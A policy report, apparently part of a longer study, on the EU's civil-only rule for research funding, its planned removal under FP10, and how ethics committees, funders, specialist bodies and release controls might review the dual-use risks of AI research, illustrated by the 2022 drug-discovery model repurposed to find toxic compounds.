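One of the invented projects uses AI to predict how viruses might mutate, in order to design drugs. The main concern is biosecurity, because someone could use the predictions to help make a biological weapon. Under the Commission's division of responsibilities, that risk would go to the security review, but it is still useful for ethics reviewers to recognise it, especially if the applicant has not.

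The course has run in France and South Africa. Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that participants found a detailed checklist well suited to a technical and fast-changing field. This is encouraging, but they do not report testing whether trained reviewers make better decisions. They also acknowledge that a checklist can become box-ticking and give a false impression that a project is safe, so they ask trainees to pick out the few concerns that could seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

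Many trained committee members still ranked hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, as the most serious problem. But Aucouturier and Grinbaum thought hallucinations had become less important in newer models, and they want trainers to stress how quickly AI changes. They also want committees to include AI ethics specialists who stay in touch with a project after approving it, because many problems appear only once the work is under way. Such follow-up would suit the disinformation detector well, but committees would need more money and staff to do it properly.

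## The civil-only rule in EU research funding and the move to end it

The Commission took the question of civil focus away from its ethics experts in 2021, but the civil-only rule stayed in force as Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe regulation. The EU has since made an exception for some companies, and the rule will probably disappear in 2028.

### What the rule forbids

The civil-only rule began as an informal practice, with the early framework programmes supporting civilian industry and member states keeping control of military research. FP7 added a security theme for subjects such as policing and border control, and limited it to civil applications. Horizon 2020's founding regulation then made the limit law for the whole programme.

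Eligibility depends on the purpose of the research rather than the technology. A consortium can get a grant to help delivery drones navigate, even though an army could use the same software, but not to guide missiles. Under the Commission's guidance on civil focus, projects may develop technology that suits both civil and military users and may include military partners, provided the research itself aims only at civil uses.

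This makes the rule workable, since most useful technologies have some military use. It also makes the rule easy to evade, because a team can leave military customers out of its proposal. The maritime security consortium tried this only after the panel had objected. Reviewers under Horizon 2020 rarely recorded doubts about civil focus.

### How the European Defence Fund handles ethics

The EU pays for military research through the European Defence Fund, which began in 2021 with almost €8 billion for seven years. It followed a €90 million trial that started in 2017. The Fund is legally part of Horizon Europe but has its own budget and regulation, (EU) 2021/697.

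Its ethics procedure follows the same steps as the civil one, from self-assessment to conditions in the grant. Under the regulation, independent experts support the Commission, in particular those with expertise in defence ethics. They can assess whether a project respects international law and ethical principles, but they cannot object to it merely because it is military.

The Fund cannot support anything that international law prohibits. It also cannot support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack human targets, but it can support early-warning systems and countermeasures against such weapons.

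The second exclusion covers only strikes against people, so a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself could qualify for funding. It also requires only that meaningful human control be possible, and the regulation does not define "meaningful". A developer could argue that a button to cancel each strike was enough, even if the operator had three seconds to press it. Ethics experts therefore have to judge how soldiers would use the system in practice.

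The Fund's applicants do not have to answer the Horizon Europe question about "plausible alternative uses" of AI, which is strange because criminals and repressive governments can misuse military software too.

### From the white paper to the first defence call

In January 2024 the Commission's white paper set out three options for research with both civil and military uses. The EU could keep its civil and military programmes apart but connect them better, drop the civil-only rule in selected parts of the next framework programme, or create a separate fund for such research.

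The Commission's proposal for FP10, published on 16 July 2025, went further than the second option. It dropped the civil-only rule across the whole programme and allowed support for dual-use projects. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, called the new programme "dual use by default".

Governments were more cautious at first. On 30 September 2025, research ministers said they would accept dual-use projects if the EU limited them, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Two weeks later, MEPs raised concerns about dual use when Zaharieva presented the proposal to the industry and research committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal*.

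Meanwhile the EU amended its existing programme through a package known as the defence mini-omnibus. Parliament adopted it by 519 votes to 119 on 16 December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025). The preamble to the agreed text, attached to the Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chair of the ITRE Committee in the European Parliament* (2025), describes a "targeted exception" to the civil-only rule. The exception applies only until the current budget ends in 2027 and does not settle what happens afterwards.

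The exception covers two schemes of the European Innovation Council (EIC). The EIC's Accelerator can now support innovations with possible military uses, as long as the project also advances the civil use. The EIC's scheme for larger investments can support critical defence technologies, even if they have no civil use.

The Commission put this into practice in June 2026. Companies working on dual-use technology such as AI, robotics or quantum computing can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). A separate €100 million call covers defence technology such as drones and missile defence. No EU programme had bought shares in defence companies before.

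In October the EU also adopted AGILE, a €115 million programme for small companies developing defence products (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026). Parliament had backed it by 536 votes to 101. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026) reports that it will also help companies adapt civilian technology for military use. So a project can stay exclusively civil throughout its Horizon grant and then get EU money to turn the result into a military product.

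### What is law and what is still a draft

Member states agreed most of their position on FP10 in June 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), their text makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme and lets the EIC fund innovation aimed at defence, up to a capped share of the innovation budget. This goes much further than the limited opening ministers had described nine months earlier, although the cap is a real restriction.

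Parliament's position is less clear. Its lead negotiator on the regulation, Christian Ehler, had previously shared some of the worries about dual use. In *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation*, Ehler (2026) proposed deleting a passage that would have given the EIC a programme for defence and dual-use start-ups modelled on DARPA, the US military research agency. His replacement text kept the American model of powerful programme managers but removed the reference to defence. He justified the change by the need for more independent managers, so it is weak evidence of opposition to military research.

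The industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. It wants €200 billion for the programme, against the Commission's €175 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The full Parliament still had to approve this position, and talks with member states could start only once governments had agreed a complete mandate, including the funding. In late November, Parliament was still debating the long-term budget on which that funding depends (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

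The civil-only rule is unlikely to be the main dispute when talks begin. In Euresearch's *Newsletter October 2026* (2026), Laurin Reding, who heads the Swiss research office in Brussels, wrote that the negotiating parties broadly agreed to leave the rule out of FP10. Reding expected a much harder argument over how closely to tie FP10 to the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would support industry.

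At the start of December 2026, the position was as follows:

| Measure | Status | Military research |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe's civil-only rule | Law until the end of 2027 | Forbidden in most of the programme |
| EIC exception | Law, in use since June 2026 | Dual-use projects, and defence technology in one investment scheme |
| European Defence Fund | Law until the end of 2027 | Allowed, with its own ethics rules |
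| AGILE | Adopted in October 2026 | Allowed, for small companies |
| FP10 | Under negotiation | Dual-use projects throughout, and some defence projects in the EIC, under member states' text |
| European Competitiveness Fund | Under negotiation | Would take over the Defence Fund's activities |

A researcher who applies for an ordinary Horizon Europe grant in 2027 must therefore still propose exclusively civil work.

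### Arguments for opening the programme

The main argument for the change is security. In the preamble to the mini-omnibus, lawmakers cited Russia's war against Ukraine and private investors' reluctance to finance defence companies. They also judged existing programmes, including the Defence Fund, too slow and inflexible to give small companies the help they need.

Supporters add that separate programmes waste money. If a rescue service and an army both need drones that can navigate without satellite signals, two teams may get grants to solve the same problem. The current regulation already requires the Commission to avoid unnecessary duplication, but a civil team has little reason to look for military partners when mentioning them could endanger its grant.

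Many technologies are also dual-use regardless of the rules. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) cites drones and satellite communications, which became military assets in Ukraine. The article previews a study for STOA, the European Parliament's science advisory panel, by consultants who want the EU to prioritise dual-use technology in its next budget. One of them, Nadine Whelpton, says Europe has one of the highest concentrations of quantum researchers but holds only about 10% of patents in the field, compared with 49% for the United States. Whelpton thinks the biggest obstacle is the shortage of risk capital for growing companies.

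That is a good argument for the EIC's investments, but a much weaker one for opening grants for basic research, where Whelpton says Europe already does well.

### Arguments against

René Repasi, Parliament's negotiator on the decision that will implement FP10, worries that military money comes with confidentiality requirements, limits on researchers from outside the EU, legal clauses and extensive paperwork (Science|Business, *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*). These could restrict what academics publish and whom they work with.

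The 2026 defence call shows that the concern about foreign partners is realistic. It is open to companies in the EU, Ukraine and the European Economic Area countries that have joined Horizon Europe. Britain and Switzerland take part in Horizon Europe but do not belong to the Economic Area, so their companies cannot apply. For dual-use innovation, the Commission may also exclude companies under foreign control. Such limits make sense for missile defence but would do a lot of damage if they were extended to ordinary university research.

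Whether they spread will depend on how FP10 separates the two. In its June 2026 analysis of the member states' text, the European University Association (EUA) objects that dual-use work could take place outside the calls meant for it. It wants calls for dual-use work to be clearly identified and have strong safeguards, and is especially concerned about the part of the programme that funds basic science.

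In *Research security and universities*, the EUA's Sergiu-Matei Lucaci points out that European governments have no shared definition of dual use. Lucaci writes that internationally the term usually describes an exception, such as research that could help make biological weapons. If every project counts as dual-use by default, universities may start to treat all knowledge as a potential weapon and avoid foreign partners altogether. This could make it harder to spot the few projects that need real precautions.

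Separate calls would also help researchers who object to military work. Some German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, and individual scientists may hold the same view. At present they can join nearly any Horizon Europe project knowing that its purpose is civil. Under FP10, a doctoral student hired to improve medical sensors could find out halfway through the project that the consortium also wants to sell the sensors to an army. Labelling dual-use calls in advance would let researchers decide whether they accept military uses before they join.

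Austria takes a middle position. In a Council of the EU record of national statements, it supports dual-use research in FP10 but regrets that the programme would fund purely military research, which it wants the Competitiveness Fund to finance instead. Austria's proposal resembles the compromise on stem cells, in which the EU left the most disputed step to other funders. But the Competitiveness Fund is also EU money, so Austria would still help pay for military research, and the change would mainly protect the civil character of the research programme.

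### What would change for ethics reviewers

In the same record, Germany welcomes Article 21(10) of the member states' FP10 draft, which keeps the current programme's binding ethical exclusions. Germany also wants the Commission to repeat its promise not to fund research that destroys human embryos.

The Council's summary of its main changes describes a new article on research security but does not mention ethics review. The article would require the EU to identify, assess and reduce risks, and would allow restrictions on who takes part and on what happens to the results. Research security is mainly meant to keep sensitive knowledge from hostile states and other unwanted recipients, so it offers little protection if a lawful recipient abuses the results.

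Suppose a team is developing software that finds people in drone footage, for use in mountain rescue. Today, if the team writes in its proposal that infantry units would also buy the software, scientific evaluators have a reason to object. Under FP10, military use could be an acceptable aim, and in a dual-use call the funder might welcome it.

The danger of malicious reuse would be the same whether or not the original team had soldiers in mind. A militia could copy the software to hunt for refugees in either case, and the civil-only rule was never designed to prevent this. iBorderCtrl, the lie detector for travellers, had an entirely civil purpose and still raised serious human rights concerns.

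Ending the rule could help reviewers, because a team that no longer has to hide its military customers can explain who they are and what controls it plans. But reviewers would lose a simple reason to look more closely, which sometimes mattered, as in the maritime case. They would also have to distinguish between military uses, since an army might use the rescue software to find its own wounded, choose targets or watch civilians in occupied territory. Judging these uses requires knowledge of the laws of war, which a specialist in consent forms or data protection may not have.

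The Defence Fund's rules already call for experts in defence ethics, and FP10 could do the same for projects with a declared military aim. FP10 would also need its own exclusion for autonomous weapons, because the existing one covers only money from the Defence Fund. If the Competitiveness Fund replaces the Defence Fund, lawmakers will have to write the exclusion into the new fund's law as well.

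The forms should also require applicants with dual-use AI projects to answer both the Defence Fund's questions about autonomous weapons and Horizon Europe's question about plausible alternative uses. Otherwise a team could describe in detail how soldiers would control its software without considering who else might get hold of it.

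## Can ethics review judge the dual-use risks of AI research?

Dual use here means harmful use that the researchers did not intend, whether or not it is military. Horizon Europe asks applicants about "plausible alternative uses" of their AI, but people who have studied the problem disagree about who should judge whether the answers are good enough. Some would train existing ethics committees, some want funders to run a separate review of effects on society, and others would copy the specialist bodies that examine dangerous work in biology. Sceptics doubt that anyone can foresee misuse from a project plan, and would instead control the release of results or punish the misuse itself.

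### Train the committees that already exist

Many universities already have ethics committees that know how to question a research plan. Training them to assess dual-use risks is cheaper than building a new institution, and researchers would have only one form to fill in. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal for the life sciences, would add standard screening questions to ethics and biosafety forms. Committee members, lead researchers and students would take compulsory training based on real controversies, such as the 2011 studies of how H5N1 bird flu spreads. A national panel would advise on the hardest cases, and low-risk projects would get a quicker review.

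Much of this would work for AI too. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), a report on German research, describes a similar arrangement already in place at the University of Mannheim. The university's ethics committee also reviews research that could threaten security, and adds two members with relevant expertise for such cases.

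Most committees would start without much of the expertise and resources they need to judge these risks. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and ten administrators from ten health research committees in Tanzania for *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*. Two-thirds of the members had more than five years' experience, but only one was an information technologist. An administrator said that staff could check whether a form was complete but not whether an algorithm was fair. Another called monitoring AI research after approval "nearly impossible with current resources". The committees also had too little money and too few reviewers, and training would not solve those problems.

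Richer countries have related problems. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that American boards are poorly prepared to review data plans for AI health studies. These findings are about data and bias rather than misuse, but a committee that cannot tell whether a diagnostic tool is biased is unlikely to predict any better how someone might abuse it.

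Training committee members does not change what committees may consider. Under US rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of research as risks, however well their members understand them. Some German ethics committees have taken on security questions, but Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that the committees' forms still focus mainly on the welfare of test subjects. Training will achieve little unless the rules and forms also change and AI projects without human subjects have to go to a committee.

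### Review effects on society before releasing the money

Researchers often do not address misuse on their own initiative. Kaffee and colleagues' survey, completed by 48 people, ran from April to June 2022. It found that 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% often or always considered it. Almost a third (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse, and another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse but did not explain how they could tell. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support they got from their institutions.

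The sample is small. Another 208 people started the survey without finishing it, and nearly all the respondents lived in Europe or North America. The subject probably attracted people who already worried about misuse, so the proportion of the field that does nothing may be higher. At least one respondent did not share that worry and wrote, "Please don't ruin science." The survey closed five months before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

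Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions, which authors can use when planning a project and again before publishing:

- Did you explain the intended use of what you created?
- Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
- Could it have a military application?
- Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups?
- Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
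- Did you use your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
- Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse?
- Did its ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it?

The checklist is short enough for people to complete, but the makers of almost any good text generator would have to answer yes to the question about manipulation, so the answer does not help separate dangerous projects from the rest. The last question concerns an approval that many boards have no authority to give. Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist only as a starting point.

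Kaffee and colleagues' definition, on which the checklist is based, excludes "sanction", meaning harm that those in power regard as justified, such as penalties for breaking the law. Read strictly, the definition would not cover a government that used a language model to find and punish dissidents under its own laws. The checklist is better in this respect, because its question about government surveillance would cover that case.

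A funder can demand more than a checklist because researchers want its money. Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* that every application for AI funding explain how the team will make its system trustworthy. The funder would review this statement and then monitor whether the team keeps its promises.

Stanford University has tested a similar idea, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Applicants for grants from a Stanford AI institute write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce these risks, including any that could arise if others build on their work.

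The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, whose members come from nine departments including computer science, philosophy and medicine, meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can ask researchers to respond and, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision but pays nothing until the review is over.

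In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals and sent 16 back for further work:

| | Large grants | Seed grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Sent back | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Supported in the end | 6 | 35 | 41 |

Panel members raised at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals. Applicants mentioned dual use in ten of their statements, and panel members raised it in eight of their responses. In part of Horizon 2020, by contrast, experts flagged dual use in at most 1.4% of the proposals on the main lists. The figures are not directly comparable, because Stanford's proposals were all about AI and Horizon 2020's reviewers used a narrower, military definition. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers find more when the form includes an open question about society.

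Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals had not gone back would do so only if they had to. However, only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could point to a specific change. One of them was considering making privacy the main research question of a project on sensing in buildings. Another researcher said the thought of the panel had made the team spend two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology".

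These results show that the review was tolerable and made people think, but not that it prevented harm. Bernstein and colleagues were evaluating a review process they had created, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. Some researchers had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review.

Two of the cases they describe show how hard it is to turn a worry about misuse into a safeguard. One team wanted to build remote-sensing models, which analyse data collected from a distance, for environmental work. The team admitted that authoritarian governments could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to collect their own data. Panel members replied that naming a danger does not prevent it, and that the team was assuming what those governments would prefer. The panel then let the project through without asking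 the team to respond.

The other team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After the panel pressed for specific protections, the researchers described how they would protect the data but not what should happen once someone sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the technology's privacy features in every paper, but this will not stop an employer from buying a version without them.

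The review has continued. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on its first five years in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* to urge the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants.

### Create specialist bodies

A philosopher and a computer scientist may miss a danger that a toxicologist or a weapons inspector would spot at once. A specialist body can recruit such people, handle secret material and apply what it learns from one case to the next. Biology has had such bodies for years, so their record can be examined.

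Germany's committees on the ethics of security-relevant research, known as KEFs, grew out of the dispute over the 2011 bird flu experiments. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that institutions set up these committees. KEFs cover every field and look for knowledge, products or technologies that others could misuse to harm people, the environment or peace. By September 2024 at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies were advising more than 300 institutions.

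Surveys of the German committees found only 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and the committees advised outright against nine of them. The true number is certainly higher, because only about half of the contact persons at German institutions answered the latest survey. Respondents also estimated their committee's visibility at below 50% on average, so some researchers with a dangerous project may not know whom to ask.

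The latest survey, for 2022 and 2023, recorded 30 cases. Only two came from computer science, although the subject was missing for half of the cases. Committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and 11 with conditions. They rejected two completely, one because it was plainly an arms project and the other because its Chinese partners worked with the military. Reviewers could see both problems in the project plans, which is much easier than predicting how others will use published results.

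Some of the conditions did deal with misuse, though. One was that researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens should bring any risky results back to the committee before publishing them. This is a good rule because nobody has to predict the results. Reviewers of AI research could copy it by asking to see a model's test results before release.

German policy has since moved towards protecting knowledge from foreign states. In December 2025 the federal research ministry, the states and the main research organisations agreed on key points for a national platform, which the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety* describes as a way to protect research, partnerships and infrastructure. *Research and Knowledge Security* (2026), guidance from the German cybersecurity centre ATHENE, lists espionage and leaks of dual-use knowledge among the dangers.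 These are serious problems, but protecting unpublished models from spies does not stop fraudsters from misusing published ones. The Leopoldina has announced that the national committee supporting the KEFs will continue until 2030.

American policy has changed more abruptly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The White House published one on 28 July 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens that could cause a pandemic, according to ASPR's web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

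The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that an independent board will now assess projects that might fall under the ban, instead of the funding agencies. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from using a limited list of pathogens to judging research by its possible consequences.

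A rule about consequences makes sense in principle, since a list will always miss new dangers, but it is harder to follow than a list. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

The government also plans to have agencies jointly monitor the combination of AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Officials were therefore only starting to work out what to do about AI, even in the field with the most experience of dual-use control.

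### Control the release, or punish the misuse

Sceptics of early review argue that at the proposal stage there is no model to test, and the people who might abuse it are unknown. Once the model exists, they say, its makers can try to misuse it themselves and then decide who should have access. The makers can publish the paper but keep the model private, or share it only with people who identify themselves. Kaffee and colleagues also cite work on building a block into a language model to make it harder to adapt for harmful tasks.

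They summarise a broader case against forbidding research that Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope made in 2009. Countries rarely agree on such bans, so the work can move abroad. Laws on fast-moving science soon become outdated, and politicians may use them to serve their own narrow interests. Nobody can reliably predict which advances will prove harmful. Marchant and Pope would therefore outlaw the misuse of research and let scientists decide when to limit publication.

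Laws against misuse have a great advantage over ethics review, because they apply to the person who does the harm. A student who publishes a useful translation tool should not have to answer for a fraudster who uses it to write scam messages. But prosecutors can act only after a crime, and only if they can find the criminal. Laws against misuse are also of no use against a government whose own laws allow it to misuse a tool.

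Release controls are weak in a different way, because the people who decide on release are usually the ones who want to publish. Researchers build careers on papers and on tools that others use. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, researchers discussed misuse mostly while choosing ideas and writing papers, and less after submission. Release decisions therefore need an outside reviewer too, so release controls change when ethics review happens more than they replace it.

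### A drug-discovery model that found poisons

A case from 2022 tests all four approaches. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic helps drug developers avoid dangerous compounds. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that a team used AI of this kind to look for toxic compounds instead. Within a few hours it identified thousands, many largely unknown and some potentially usable as weapons. Producing a weapon would still take much more work, because someone would have to make most of the substances and test whether they were stable and worked as predicted.

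The team meant no harm. Its paper opens with a conference series the Swiss government set up to track scientific developments that could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Two team members worked for the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and grants from the US National Institutes of Health supported the research.

An ordinary ethics committee would probably never have seen the project, because it involved no human subjects. If the committee's form had included a question about misuse, a trained member might have realised that software for avoiding poisons could also be used to find them. The member would have needed to know some chemistry or ask a chemist.

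A Stanford-style panel would have had a better chance, because every applicant must describe the risks to society and public money gave the funder some power over the team. The panel would have met before the team received the money, early enough to demand restrictions on access to the software, though it is less certain that it would have demanded them. The applicants could have replied that hostile governments already had chemists, much as the remote-sensing team said that authoritarian states could collect their own data.

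A specialist committee would almost certainly have recognised the danger if the team had asked it for advice. Members of Germany's national committee later used this study to test their review questions in a simulated consultation. The exercise was useful, but everyone already knew the research was dangerous. In practice, a KEF depends on researchers to recognise that they have a problem, and it advises research institutions, not American drug companies.

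The new American ban would probably not have applied to the search for toxic chemicals, because it concerns changes to biological agents. But the policy's definition of life sciences includes pharmaceutical research, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, so its wider review requirements might have applied.

Control at release could have kept the list of compounds and the adapted model private. Someone with relevant expertise did review the paper before publication. One of the two reviewers whom the journal thanked was Carina Prunkl, who had studied the ethics statements at NeurIPS. However, drug developers often use this type of software, and one team's restraint does not stop others from repeating the experiment.

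| Approach | Would it have caught the danger? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ethics committee | Only if the project had to go to it and the form asked about misuse | Before the research |
| Society review by the funder | Probably, but it might have accepted a weak safeguard | Before the grant |
| Specialist dual-use body | Almost certainly, if the team had asked | Before the search for poisons, or before publication |
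| Control at release | Yes for this team's results, but not for other teams with similar software | Before publication |

The best time to intervene was probably when the team decided to look for poisons, which may have been long after the original grant review. Horizon Europe requires researchers to report substantial new ethics issues during a project, and the search for poisons would clearly have been one. This rule takes little work to apply and does not require a panel to foresee such issues, but it relies on researchers noticing that their project has changed.

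### What a reviewer can foresee

The drug case also weakens the claim that nobody can foresee misuse from a proposal. It is fairly obvious, once someone raises it, that a tool for recognising poisons would interest people who want to poison others. A reviewer only needs to recognise that risk, not predict which criminal will use the software or when.

The sceptics' case is stronger for general-purpose models. A team proposing a better language model could list fraud, propaganda, malicious code and many other harmful uses, but the same list would apply to every rival proposal, so it would not help a funder decide which project to restrict. For such projects, tests on the finished model are far more informative than speculation beforehand.

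But a review at release can usually only limit who gets a system, while an early review can change what researchers build. One Stanford interviewee thought the panel's comments on data collection could have changed the project if the team had not already collected the data. A narrow tool with an obvious potential for abuse is worth stopping or redesigning early, but a general model needs its main review after training. Funders could review projects at both stages by holding back part of the grant until the team had shown its test results.

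### Expertise and the power to refuse

Stanford's panel had a wide range of members, but some applicants wanted more help than it gave. A medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether the benefits outweighed the ethical problems. Judging how much a concern matters is harder than raising it, because it requires evidence about who has the motive and skill to exploit a technology. Police, security researchers and people who work with victims of surveillance may know more about this than most professors.

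Many institutions could share these scarce experts by calling them in as extra committee members, as Mannheim does, or by referring hard cases to a national panel. Local committees would still need enough training to know when to seek their help.

Expert advice is of limited use if researchers can ignore it, as they normally can in Germany, where the committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs) advise but the researcher makes the final decision. The Joint Committee of DFG and Leopoldina (2020), which supports the KEFs, does not want to set general "red lines" for research. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that self-regulation by scientists is not enough to protect biosecurity. The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, had recommended a national law instead.

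One advantage of advisory committees is that researchers may talk more openly to people who cannot stop their work. A scientist who fears a ban has a reason to make a project sound as harmless as possible. This argument works well for most projects but badly for the worst ones, where the researcher is the person least likely to see the danger. The Zurich team that tested AI persuasion on Reddit received advice from a committee but ran its experiment without following all of it.

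Funders have found a sensible compromise, in which the committee only advises but the funder can refuse to pay. In at least one German programme, applicants must consult their institution's KEF, if it has one, and include the result in their application. Stanford's review works in much the same way, but its panel eventually supported every proposal in the first year, so it is not yet clear from that year whether the institute would have rejected a project that its own scientific reviewers wanted.

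### The cost to open science

Restrictions can also do harm. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out that leaving research undone may be unethical if it prevents the development of a vaccine or another important protection. In the United States, for example, officials paused 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function risks, and the pause continues. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu (虎嗅网) also reports that some of the paused work involves antibodies with no direct connection to pathogens. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, accused the government of trying to discourage all infectious-disease research.

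Restrictions on publication have also caused trouble. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) recounts that when American officials asked their biosecurity advisory board about publishing the bird flu studies, the board first opposed full publication and then changed its mind. If specialists can reach opposite conclusions about two papers they can read, a committee that has only a project plan should be modest about its predictions.

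Openness has particular benefits in AI. Other researchers need access to a model to check its makers' claims, find its biases and develop defences against abuse. Small universities and poorer countries may depend on free models because they cannot afford to train their own. Limiting access can shut out people with legitimate purposes, as Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody can undo an open release.

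This difference justifies a brief delay much more easily than a ban. German committees took between a week and three months to handle an enquiry, which is a modest wait for a project that lasts years. A longer review before release would be reasonable for the few models that give people a dangerous new ability, but a waste of time for a slightly better grammar checker.

### Research that no public funder pays for

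Companies build the strongest AI models, mostly with their own money, so they do not need an EU grant, a Stanford seed grant or a German committee's advice. Shaw and colleagues note that in some countries, research by companies falls entirely outside ethics rules. Even if public funders improve their reviews, they will therefore miss the models with the most potential for misuse.

Some companies review their own research. Microsoft began an ethics programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals, and it helped inspire Stanford's programme. But a company that loses money by delaying a product is in a worse position to judge that product than an outsider.

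Biology has the same gap in the United States. The 2026 policy applies only to federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a new law to extend it to private laboratories. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the same gap in the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders and urges Congress to extend them to everyone. Germany's legal rules on risky pathogen experiments also apply to private laboratories, which shows that a government can regulate dangerous research it does not fund.

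Legislators could require outside tests before anyone releases a sufficiently capable AI model, whoever funded it. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this, but exempts most research. A law that also covered research would be hard to write without burdening every doctoral student who trains a small model.

Review by funders would still be useful, because companies use published academic methods and some take public money. The makers of the drug-discovery model took public money, so their funder could have attached conditions to the grant. If they had paid for the work themselves, only a law could have forced them to show it to anyone.
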